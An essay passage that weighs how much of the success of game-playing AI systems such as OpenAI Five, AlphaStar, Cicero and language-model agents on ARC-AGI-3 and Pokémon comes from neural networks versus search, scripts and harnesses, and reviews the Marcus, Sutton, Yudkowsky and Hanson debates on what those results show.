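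The restricted pool of heroes also made it feasible to select them by calculation. Seventeen heroes can form two teams of five in 4,900,896 ways, so OpenAI could calculate the network's predicted chance of winning for every one, then work backwards to find the best choice at each turn. With all 117 heroes there would be about 2 × 10^16 combinations, far too many to list. The selection program was therefore a form of search, although it ran before the game began and relied on the network to judge the final lineups.

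Hero selection may have mattered in the match against OG. In the first game, the network's estimate of OpenAI Five's chance of winning rose from 52.8% at the start of selection to 65.1% after the human team's first choice. But the estimate reflects how OpenAI Five played the heroes, and may not have been accurate for human opponents. The rise also came from the human team's choice, so it doesn't measure how much the selection program improved on a simpler method.

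Better evidence for the contribution of training comes from Rerun, a second program that Berner and colleagues later trained from scratch with the final environment and network design. OpenAI Five had trained over ten months while the team kept changing the game interface and the network. Rerun took two months and about a fifth of the computation, yet it won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. Under the Elo formula, that is a gap of at least 675 points, although games between related programs can exaggerate differences. Both programs presumably used the same scripts, so the gain came from a better training run. This doesn't show that the scripts were unimportant, because both programs may have depended on them.

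OpenAI also let the public play against the program for four days. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 games that people abandoned, it won 99.0%. The program was therefore very strong in the restricted version of Dota 2, but the results give no direct evidence about the full game, in which players choose from 100 more heroes.

### AlphaStar's human games and its league

StarCraft II poses some of the same problems as Dota 2. Each StarCraft II player manages an economy, builds an army and directs many units in real time without seeing the whole map. OpenAI wrote scripts for decisions such as what to buy in Dota 2, while DeepMind relied more on recordings of human games to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program.

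In January 2019, DeepMind (2019) described an early version of AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, that first learned to imitate anonymized human games. Before any further training, it beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. DeepMind put that opponent at about the level of a human in the gold league, a middle rank. The built-in opponent follows hand-written rules, so in this case imitating human play was more effective. However, those rules were meant to give ordinary players a suitable opponent, not to play as strongly as possible.

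The version DeepMind presented in October was much stronger. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that it reached the highest league, Grandmaster, with each of the game's three races and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Imitation alone had not come close to this level. The January and October versions also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't show exactly how much the later training added.

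That later training took place in a *league* of many agents, which DeepMind used to reduce self-play's tendency to cycle through the same strategies. In ordinary self-play, an agent might learn an early attack, then a defense against it, then a slower strategy that beats the defense but loses to the early attack. In AlphaStar's league, different agents trained against different groups of opponents, which made it harder for an agent to succeed with a strategy that was easy to counter. The league is part of the training procedure and therefore counts as deep learning, although people designed its structure.

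Human games still influenced AlphaStar after the imitation stage. According to DeepMind (2019), the league started only from agents that had learned from human games. Berner and colleagues add that training used statistics from those games to guide decisions such as the order of constructing buildings. They compare this with OpenAI Five's scripts for buying items. Both methods use human knowledge for decisions whose benefits appear much later.

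In training, AlphaStar also used a value network that could see information about the opponent that its policy network could not. This made the estimate of who was ahead more accurate, and Berner and colleagues report that it improved training. AlphaStar did not need this information in a match, because it used only its policy to choose actions.

The interface could also make a program weaker. In real-time strategy games, a player who acts faster can control more units well, so a program with no speed limit might win through dexterity rather than better decisions. To make the comparison with people fairer, DeepMind limited how quickly AlphaStar could act. Removing the limit in an ablation would probably make the program stronger, so a Shapley calculation based on win rate could give the limit negative credit.

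### Cicero's planner, language model and filters

Cicero, the Diplomacy program that Meta presented in November 2022, has the clearest division into modules. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. They negotiate in private, write their moves in secret, and reveal them at the same time. Players usually need allies to make progress, but they don't have to keep their promises.

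Cicero handles negotiation and moves in four steps. In an invented example, it plays France, and England has proposed a joint attack on Germany.

1. *Prediction.* Cicero uses the board and the conversations to estimate what the other players will do. It might conclude that England will probably attack as promised.
2. *Planning.* The planning module chooses moves that should work well against those predictions. It might decide to join the attack but keep one army at home in case England breaks its promise.
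3. *Writing.* The language model writes messages that support the plan, such as a request for England to move a fleet.
4. *Filtering.* Filters remove messages that are unclear or would harm Cicero's position, such as one that tells Germany about the attack.

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues tested Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league. Meta AI reports that Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is strong evidence that Cicero could compete with experienced online players, but it doesn't show how Cicero would have done against the best players or which of its parts explain its results.

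Removing one module at a time might not settle that question either, because the modules depend on each other. Cicero could still choose moves without its language model, but it couldn't negotiate. If the planning module were removed instead, Cicero could still produce messages, but something else would have to set its goals for the conversation.

Writing in Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis emphasized that *game theory* had given Cicero's developers a strong starting point and was prominent in how the program chose its strategy. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In Diplomacy, a player's best move depends on what the others will do, which depends on what they expect that player to do. Meta had already developed the game-theoretic part of Cicero in earlier work on a version of Diplomacy without conversation, which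 Marcus and Davis considered impressive in itself.

They took Cicero as a sign that progress in AI is "not all about scaling", meaning it doesn't come only from larger networks and more training. Cicero's structure supports this reading, because people divided the task into parts and decided how they should work together. The earlier work on the game without conversation also shows that the strategic part was useful without a language model, though in a simpler game.

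However, the planning module relies on policy and value networks, so it is not an alternative to deep learning. The language model also learned from human data, including messages from players on the site webDiplomacy.net (supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, 2022). Cicero therefore shows that a hybrid built largely from trained networks can play Diplomacy well. It is weaker evidence that such a structure is necessary, since a larger language model might have learned to plan without a separate module. Testing that would require entering a language model without the planner in the same league and comparing its results with Cicero's.

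## Language models that play games: the model and the harness

Cicero's language model was one module among several, but in most game-playing agents built since 2023, a general-purpose language model makes nearly all the decisions. The rest of the program, called the harness, connects the model to the game. When such an agent's score jumps, the model or the harness may have improved, and often both have.

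### What a harness does in one turn

A language model receives text, and often images, and produces more text. It can't press a button, and from one request to the next it has only the information that the software sends it. In an invented game where the player has to open a door on a grid of 64×64 coloured cells, one turn might go as follows.

1. *Describing the screen.* The harness writes the grid as text, with one character for the colour of each cell, which makes 4,096 characters. Other harnesses send a screenshot.
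2. *Adding notes and history.* The harness adds the allowed actions, earlier screens and moves, and any notes the model chose to keep, such as "the red switch opens the door".
3. *Trimming the context.* The *context* is all the text the model receives at once, and its length is limited. If the limit is 175,000 characters, at most 42 of these screens fit. The harness must then drop the oldest ones or replace them with a summary.
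4. *Offering tools.* The model may be able to call other programs. A path-finding tool, for example, takes a destination and returns the moves that lead there.
5. *Carrying out the action.* The model usually reasons in text before it names an action. The harness sends the action to the game and collects the new screen. It may keep the reasoning for the next turn or throw it away.

These parts differ in how much of the playing they do. A path-finding tool is a form of search, while the model's written reasoning counts as deep learning because the trained network produces it. Even trimming the context made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3.

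### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by trying things. People with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, while every leading model scored below 1%.

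The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

score = (human actions / AI actions)², but never more than 1

The human figure at launch was the second-best result among ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, a program that needs 20 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight. A score of 0.5% therefore doesn't mean a model solved one game in 200. A person can also score well below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

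Squaring also magnifies the effect of saving actions. A program that goes from four times the human number of actions to twice that number raises its score from about 6% to 25%. A harness can therefore raise the score substantially just by stopping the model from repeating old experiments.

### Scores by model and harness

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the *Standard harness* is the same for every company's model and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's developer designed for long tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses *compaction*, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue from it.

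The table gives the main scores on ARC Prize's semi-private games, which it does not publish.

| Model | Date of score (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | March, rescored in April | 0.50% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July | 30.16% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

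The dashes mark the missing comparison, an older model with the newer harness. Without it, the rise from 0.50% to 99.9% in six months can't be cleanly divided between the model and the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. That gap of about 92 points shrinks to 55 when both models use the Standard harness.

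The Standard column is the best evidence that the models themselves improved. Its top score rose by 62 points between March and September, while the harness stayed roughly the same. In June, however, ARC Prize rewrote the prompt to invite the model to carry information forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* says it did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt might have helped them, so the March score may be slightly too low for a fair comparison.

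The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time for only the "High" setting. Astra scored 62.7% at its maximum setting and 54.8% at "High". Astra's lead is therefore probably smaller than the table suggests, although the two companies' "High" settings may not use the same amount of computation.

Scores from later in 2026 are harder to use for this purpose. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model: 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. The same column lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, which matches only Astra's Provider Adapter result, and GPT-5.6 at 7.78%, its Standard score. The column therefore mixes two test conditions, and treating it as a trend in models would attribute some of the harness's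 effect to the models.

### Estimating the missing score

In July, OpenAI ran the closest thing to the missing experiment. Its researchers, puzzled by Sol's low score, examined some of the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again at each step. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. Games can run for hundreds of screens, so Sol lost its early discoveries too.

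They then tested Sol with retained reasoning and compaction. On the 25 public games, its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Sol completed new levels, and it solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. If the whole rise had come from using fewer actions on levels that Sol could already complete, the formula implies that it would have had to cut those actions by a factor of about 1.7.

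A comparison of Sol and Opus 5 also fits this account. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles with no long history to lose, Sol scored slightly higher than Opus 5, 92.5% against 90.4%. On ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, Sol scored about a quarter as much as Opus 5. Opus 5 may be better at exploring, but the harness may also have lowered Sol's score more. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older interface to OpenAI's model that lacked features Claude's interface already offered.

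OpenAI's result allows a rough estimate of Sol's missing score with the new harness. Adding the same 25 points to Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games gives about 33%, while multiplying by the same factor of 2.9 gives about 22%. With either estimate, a Shapley calculation can split the gain from Sol with the old harness to Astra with the new one between the model and the harness. The calculation uses Astra's scores at the maximum setting in both harnesses, including 98.6% with the Provider Adapter.

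| Order | Newer model | Newer harness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | 55 | 36 | 91 |
| Harness first | 66–76 | 15–25 | 91 |
| Average | 60–66 | 25–30 | 91 |

By this estimate, the newer model accounts for between two thirds and three quarters of the gain. The newer harness helped Astra more than Sol. It closed 96% of the gap between Astra's score and 100%, compared with 29% of Sol's gap on the public games, so the model and the harness seem to reinforce each other.

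These figures depend on OpenAI's test of its own model, in its own harness, on publicly available games. ARC Prize might have gotten a different result. The estimate also covers only one pair of models. Preserving a model's reasoning helps little if the reasoning is bad, so Opus 4.6 might have gained almost nothing from the newer harness.

### How much reasoning the harness can replace

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before acting.

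| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the reasoning setting changes the score by up to 45 points. With the Provider Adapter, it hardly changes the score, though scores this close to 100% leave little room for a difference. TNW notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

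In the first row, the score rose by more than 61 points with the reasoning setting at "none", when there should have been little private reasoning to preserve. That is odd if preserved reasoning is what helps. Perhaps compaction, or a fuller record of past screens and moves, accounts for most of Astra's gain. Both features were switched together in the published tests, so their effects can't be separated.

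More reasoning could also make a run cheaper. With the Provider Adapter, the full test cost $23,457 with no reasoning and $17,332 at the maximum, presumably because more reasoning about how a game works leads to fewer wasted turns. In the 167 combinations of game and setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and were about 3.7 times faster. At maximum reasoning with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so the harness didn't raise the score by letting the model try everything.

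### Harnesses built for one game

The Provider Adapter contains nothing about any particular puzzle, but other harnesses include knowledge of specific games. In a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which it had a hand-crafted harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. People had evidently worked out much of the first game for the model. Under the working definitions, that harness is a hand-built module, and the 97.1% is mostly evidence of what the harness's designers knew.

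This is why ARC Prize kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard at launch. The foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it for the task. But it expected the best harness ideas to become part of models later, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique.

A general harness can apparently produce an equally large jump. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, claims in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Opus 5 completed every level and scored 99.95% with the company's harness, compared with the official 30.16%. The company is reporting on its own product, and if it tested on the public games, its developers could also have learned from them, even without writing rules for each one.

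If the claim holds up on games that nobody had seen, replacing Opus 5 with Astra in that harness would make almost no difference. With the Standard harness, Astra leads by more than 30 points. How much credit the model deserves depends on how much the harness helps it. This is a rather extreme case of the interaction between parts described earlier.

Added components don't always help. In ARC Prize's 2026 contest for ARC-AGI-3 programs, one of the three prizewinning entries used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, with added components. ARC Prize (2026) reports that the entry's best run had all of those components turned off. The entrant also found that results on the public games predicted the contest score poorly, so it would have been hard to tell in advance which components were worth keeping.

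### Pokémon from 2025 to 2026

Pokémon games need less guesswork than ARC-AGI-3, since most models were trained on text about them, but they take many hours. In February 2025, Anthropic had Claude 3.7 Sonnet play Pokémon Red with screenshots, a basic memory and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. The model beat three of the eight gym leaders, the game's main opponents. An older model, Claude 3.0 Sonnet, had failed to leave the house where the game begins.

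Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, that May. Its harness did much more, so the result doesn't show that Gemini was the better player. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 (2025), an independent developer built the harness, which took information directly from the game's memory and kept a map of explored areas. Gemini could also call separately prompted copies of itself to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles.

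The same report includes two runs that come close to a same-model comparison. Gemini's first complete run, during which the developer was still changing the harness, took 813 hours. A second run, with the finished harness, took about 406 hours. The better harness probably explains much of the difference, but luck may explain some of it too, since there was only one run of each.

By 2026 much of this help had become unnecessary. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a harness that supplied only images of the game. Strands Agents says the same of Anthropic's Fable 5 with a harness that took screenshots. The models did work that special code had done for Gemini a year earlier. Removing the same memory-reading code would have reduced performance greatly in 2025 and perhaps not at all in 2026.

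Sol's results also show that performance in one game can be a poor predictor of performance in another. Sol could finish a long Pokémon game but scored 7.8% on small puzzles. The puzzles were unfamiliar and the harness was less forgiving, and either could explain the difference.

### Separating sight and memory from play

Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built *lmgame-Bench* to test the parts of a harness separately, using six existing games that include Tetris, Sokoban and Super Mario Bros. Its perception module turns what is on the screen into text, and its memory module stores past moves and lessons from them. Experimenters can turn either module on or off for the same model. After testing 13 models, the researchers concluded that putting a model straight into a game was an unreliable test, partly because the models often misread the screen and partly because small changes in the prompt could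 change the result.

If a model misjudges where a box is in Sokoban and pushes the wrong one, a perception module that supplies the correct coordinates may raise the model's score a lot without improving its planning. The gain reflects how poorly the model read the screen. If the next model can read the screen accurately, the module's measured contribution will fall towards zero.

Hu and colleagues also trained a model by reinforcement learning on a single game, which improved its results in other games and in planning tasks outside games. Training can therefore build into the network some of what a harness supplies, and that part then counts as deep learning.

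### Joining a language model to search

Some researchers have returned to AlphaGo's method, this time putting a language model inside the tree search. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on board games, including chess, and then added search in two ways.

In *external* search, ordinary code runs a Monte Carlo tree search. The language model suggests moves and evaluates positions, as AlphaGo's networks did. It also works out the position after each move, so the search needs no separate simulator of the rules. In *internal* search, the researchers train the model to write out a tree of possible continuations as text and then choose a move, without any search code.

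Both methods made the model substantially stronger than when it chose its move directly, and external search brought it to grandmaster level in chess. By the working definitions, the gain from external search came from an added component and the gain from internal search came from deep learning, even though the two methods do much the same thing. They differ in whether people wrote the procedure as code or trained the network to follow it.

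This comparison favours search in one respect, because the researchers had trained their model on the games and its predictions of the next position were mostly right. A general model playing an unfamiliar game may get the rules wrong, and a search that relies on those rules will plan moves that don't work.

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*. They gave a language model a game's rules in plain English, along with records of some games, and had it write a simulator in Python. The simulator can be checked against the recorded games and corrected where it doesn't match them. A tree search then uses the simulator to choose moves. For games with hidden information, the model also writes code to guess what is hidden.

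The team tested this on ten games, four of which they invented so that the model couldn't have read about them. The search program did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves in nine of the ten. The language model supplied the knowledge in both cases and people supplied the search, so this is fairly direct evidence that an added component helped. However, the nine include games in which the two were level, and Gemini may have lost some games by attempting illegal moves, which a simulator prevents.

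### When the model writes its own tools

In these experiments, people still wrote the search. In Li and colleagues' modular-discovery work, discussed earlier, a language model wrote searches too, over many rounds of testing. GPT-6 Astra did something similar during a game. ARC Prize also ran it in PRO-LONG, a harness with a *sandbox*, an isolated space where the model could write and run code. For each game, Astra built its own tools, including programs to read the board, search algorithms and planners.

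One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find a way through the maze, then one that added the rules for combat, then one that predicted the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

As with the heuristics in Li and colleagues' work, a trained network wrote these tools, but during play the tools are code outside the network. The agent might play much worse without them. ARC Prize treats results from PRO-LONG as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that ARC Prize's human testers had no way to run code.

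Removing the sandbox would measure how much Astra relies on running code. A second experiment could give Astra's finished programs to a weaker model. If that model then played well, most of the skill needed during play would be in the code, even though the weaker model couldn't have written it. The programs are an added component in how the agent chooses its moves, but they are also a product of deep learning because Astra wrote them. With hand-written modules, the ability came from people.

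OpenAI says it trains its models to work with retained reasoning and summaries of long conversations, and uses the same features in its products. Sol's score with the Standard harness is therefore like the result of removing a component from a trained system without retraining it. A version of Sol trained to rely on visible notes might have lost less performance.

That is a good reason not to take the Standard score as the model's "true" strength, but it doesn't make the features part of the network. AlphaZero's network also trained with a search and played worse without it, and the search still counted as an added component during play. Retained reasoning and compaction are minimal added components. They contain no knowledge of the game and choose no moves, and most of what they preserve is text that the network produced. In the Duke harness, by contrast, much of the solution was in code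 that people had written for one game. Both kinds of help raised a model's score enormously, and nobody could tell from the size of the gain alone which kind the model had received.

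## What a hybrid's success says about deep learning

Many people treat AlphaGo and its successors as proof of what deep learning can do. A sceptic can accept every rating and ablation described so far and still object. In steps, the objection is:

1. People cite the sudden gains in games as evidence of deep learning's power.
2. The programs behind those gains were hybrids.
3. The parts outside the networks did much of the work.
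4. The gains are therefore weak evidence about deep learning.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has defended something close to the first three steps since 2018, but he concludes instead that the gains are good evidence for hybrids.

### Whether people credit deep learning, and whether the programs were hybrids

The first premise is easy to confirm. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes DeepMind's conclusion that a "pure reinforcement learning approach", meaning trial and error guided by rewards, could work even in the hardest domains. AlphaGo is also one of Yudkowsky's main examples of sudden progress in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Christiano answered that too few people had been interested in AI to make the smaller advances that would have come in between. If he is right, Go programs improved suddenly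 partly because a large team took up a neglected problem, as Brundage's adjustment for effort also suggests. The jump would then be weak evidence that deep learning makes progress sudden, even if neural networks produced the entire gain.

The second premise is true of AlphaGo, AlphaZero and Cicero, but not of every famous program. DQN, DeepNash and the Generals.io program choose their actions without search. Libratus had no neural network, so its win over poker professionals isn't evidence for deep learning.

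The premise also depends on how broadly people define "hybrid". *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) counts a language model as a hybrid when it runs Python code to solve a problem. It quotes François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, as calling both this combination and AlphaGo *neurosymbolic*, the usual word for joining neural networks to symbolic methods. By that standard, most of today's leading AI agents are hybrids, so the premise is true of nearly everything and can't separate programs that rely mainly on the network from those that rely mainly on hand-written code.

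### What Marcus says DeepMind built in

Marcus's 2018 paper is about how much people must build into a program before it starts to learn. He writes an agent's abilities as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing things, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. A true blank slate would have no r or k, and only a minimal a, such as a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

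DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting from a blank slate. Marcus objects that its programmers had built in tree search, the rules of Go, and the board's layout and symmetries. They had also chosen *convolutional* layers, which recognise the same pattern wherever it appears on the board. He concludes that the program shows the power of "building in the right stuff to begin with."

Marcus supported this by comparing AlphaGo Zero with DQN, which had no rules, no game-specific representation beyond the screen, score and controls, no use of symmetry and no tree search. He assumed that DQN would have failed at Go and inferred that the extra structure explained part of AlphaGo's strength. He suspected that DeepMind had tried DQN on Go and not reported the result, though he had no evidence. His inference is plausible, but the programs differ in all four ways at once, so comparing them can't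 show which differences mattered.

Marcus's distinction between built-in and learned structure also differs from the distinction between added components and deep learning. Convolution is built in, but it is part of the network, and Marcus credits it with making deep learning work. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about built-in structure and still give the network most of the credit for AlphaGo Zero.

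Later results supported only part of Marcus's view. He thought DeepMind was unlikely to match its success if it removed more of the built-in knowledge. Two years later, MuZero was still superhuman with a learned model instead of the hand-written simulator. But it kept tree search, which Marcus had called the most important difference between the Go programs and DQN. He had also expected a program for both Atari and board games to need more built-in machinery than either DQN or AlphaZero had. MuZero handled both, but it is debatable whether a learned model counts as more machinery or less.

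### Old search and a new network

The usual reply to the third premise is that Go programs had used tree search since 2006, so the network must have caused the jump. The writer Gwern, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says that progress with MCTS had stalled before AlphaGo and that programs relying on it alone were still far weaker than human champions in 2021. In the nine years before AlphaGo, developers did not reach professional level with search alone.

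This shows that search alone was not enough, but not that the network was the only cause. An argument by Yudkowsky, quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, helps explain why. He says that an earlier program with 19 of a later one's 20 critical insights need not have 95% of its ability. He thinks AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though it contained very little that was new to AI.

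Suppose a program is useless unless it has all 20 insights. Assigning credit by order of invention gives all of it to the twentieth, because adding that one makes the program work. But removing any of the other 19 would also ruin the program, so a Shapley calculation gives each insight 5%. Yudkowsky's point explains how a small addition can produce a large jump, but it is no reason to think the last addition mattered more than the others.

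The network wasn't entirely new. NeuroChess had combined a neural network with search in 1995. By 2015 developers had far faster chips and better methods for training deep networks, so "the new ingredient" was partly more computation applied to an old idea.

Even if the third premise is true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a large contribution from one part is no evidence that the other's was small. Switching off search lowered AlphaGo Zero's rating by 2,130 Elo points, but better network design had also added about 1,200.

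### Sutton's case for search and learning together

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, would divide the parts differently, separating human knowledge from methods that can use much more computation. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that researchers keep building human knowledge into their programs because it helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then levels off and the breakthrough comes from the methods that can use more computation. These methods do better in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. He considers search and learning the most important of them.

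Two of his main examples are games. He credits the 1997 chess victory over Kasparov to massive search and says learning played little part in it. He says Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge, and that this work proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at scale. He adds that learning to evaluate positions through self-play was also important in Go.

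The third premise is no objection to Sutton's view, in which AlphaGo's search and its networks are both general methods that outperform hand-written knowledge of Go. AlphaGo Zero fits this account, because DeepMind dropped the human games and hand-made features used in AlphaGo and the program became much stronger. But DeepMind also improved the network at the same time, so the gain doesn't show that dropping the games and features helped.

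Other results fit Sutton's lesson less well. OpenAI's researchers found the hand-designed bonuses important for training their Dota 2 program, and the best starting policy for search in four- and five-player Hanabi was hand-written. Sutton could answer that human knowledge always helps in the short run. His lesson is difficult to refute because he doesn't say how soon a hand-built advantage has to disappear.

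Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, published in November 2025, reports that Sutton still holds this view and thinks that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." The same article presents AlphaGo and Stockfish as successful combinations of networks with symbolic search. Sutton's view is compatible with these successes if he is objecting to hand-crafted knowledge, because a general tree search contains very little of it. The article blurs the distinction between such knowledge and search by describing his essay as a case against symbolic methods. It also says that early chess programs built on human strategies lost to programs fed lots of game data, whereas Sutton's own example was a program that won by searching.

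Marcus and Sutton could therefore agree on nearly every fact about AlphaGo. Marcus concludes that networks need symbols, while Sutton concludes that people should stop writing their own knowledge into programs. They mainly disagree about what developers should add next, and no ablation of AlphaGo could settle that.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would overtake people. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Hanson expected progress to depend on accumulated knowledge of each field and on specialised components from many companies, so that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued in 2017 that the new program favoured his own side. ("Foom" means a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities.)

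Yudkowsky stressed how simple AlphaGo Zero was. It used one network instead of two, with no hand-made features and no human games. After three days of self-play it was superhuman, without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. In two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than any human. This was faster than even Yudkowsky had expected, and he had lost money betting against such rapid progress.

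Yudkowsky also described AlphaGo Zero as built entirely out of neural nets, and mentioned tree search only as part of the older AlphaGo. But AlphaGo Zero still searched before every move, so its success is not evidence of what networks can do by themselves. The error matters less to his case against Hanson, because the tree search (MCTS) is a short, general procedure rather than a store of Go knowledge. Marcus emphasised how much people had built into the same program. Both descriptions are partly true, since the program had few parts and one of the most important, the search, was not learned.

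Yudkowsky thought other groups might be unable to copy the program because they lacked Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise. But volunteers built Leela Chess Zero on the same design, and Braun later trained a similar chess network on a single machine.

Hanson replied that computer science has produced many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was, or was built from, a new tool of this kind, and that good design matters a lot within a single tool. But most problems require complicated combinations of tools, and he saw no reason to think this was the last one needed. He therefore thought one more tool was little evidence about whether a single project could race ahead of the rest of the world. He conceded that neither view would be easy to prove wrong.

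His reply could apply to any program that plays one kind of game, however strong, so games alone can't settle the dispute. A better test is whether systems with a wide range of abilities get simpler or more complicated as they improve. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) describes one such system, Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code that surrounds the model. It was more than 500,000 lines long, and researchers estimated that 98.4% of it was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model selects an action and the program carries it out.

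That much code seems to favour Hanson, but Infobae also reports that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said his team deletes instructions and code with every new model. He said most of what remains, apart from the visual interface, is for security, permissions and automatic checks. Yudkowsky would expect this trend towards simplicity, though the evidence for it is one developer's account. The 98.4% also doesn't measure how much credit the code deserves, because those lines don't include the network's weights.

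### What each conclusion would need

Disputes about hybrids often run three conclusions together. They require different evidence, and a program can support one of them without supporting the others.

| Conclusion | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| Deep learning was necessary for the gain | The best program that people could build without it, given similar hardware and effort, falls well short |
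| Deep learning was sufficient for the gain | A network reaches the same level with no search or hand-built help, in training or in play |
| The gain will carry over to tasks without a simulator | The same methods succeed where nobody can supply exact rules or unlimited practice, on tasks the developers hadn't prepared for |

#### Necessary

Deep learning was not necessary for superhuman chess or for beating professionals at two-player poker, because programs without neural networks did both. In Go it probably was necessary, given the other methods known in 2015. The failure of pure MCTS in later years is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because most leading developers switched to networks after AlphaGo and few people kept working on programs without them.

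A direct test would be a serious attempt to build a strong program without a neural network. Case and Danger made such an attempt in 2026 on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program, AlexNot, looks for a short set of rules that explains the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. Combined with the previous year's best neural program, it scored 31.53% in the contest.

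AlexNot shows that a program can solve some ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network. It doesn't show that networks are unnecessary for scoring above 90%, as leading language models do. The comparison is also uneven, because two people built AlexNot, while companies spent enormous sums on the language models. A similar project in Go, using modern hardware, would better show how necessary AlphaGo's networks were.

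#### Sufficient

The Generals.io program, which beat the best human players without search, is the clearest case in which deep learning was enough. Go has no comparable result, because even AlphaGo Zero's raw network had learned from search.

Most of Marcus's recent writing is about whether deep learning is enough. He doesn't want to abandon it, and he objects when people accuse him of that. He claims that networks learn well but generalise badly, and that symbolic methods have the opposite strengths. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he cites a 2026 experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. The experiment compared networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements with a hybrid that used a network for recognition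 and a symbolic planner for choosing moves.

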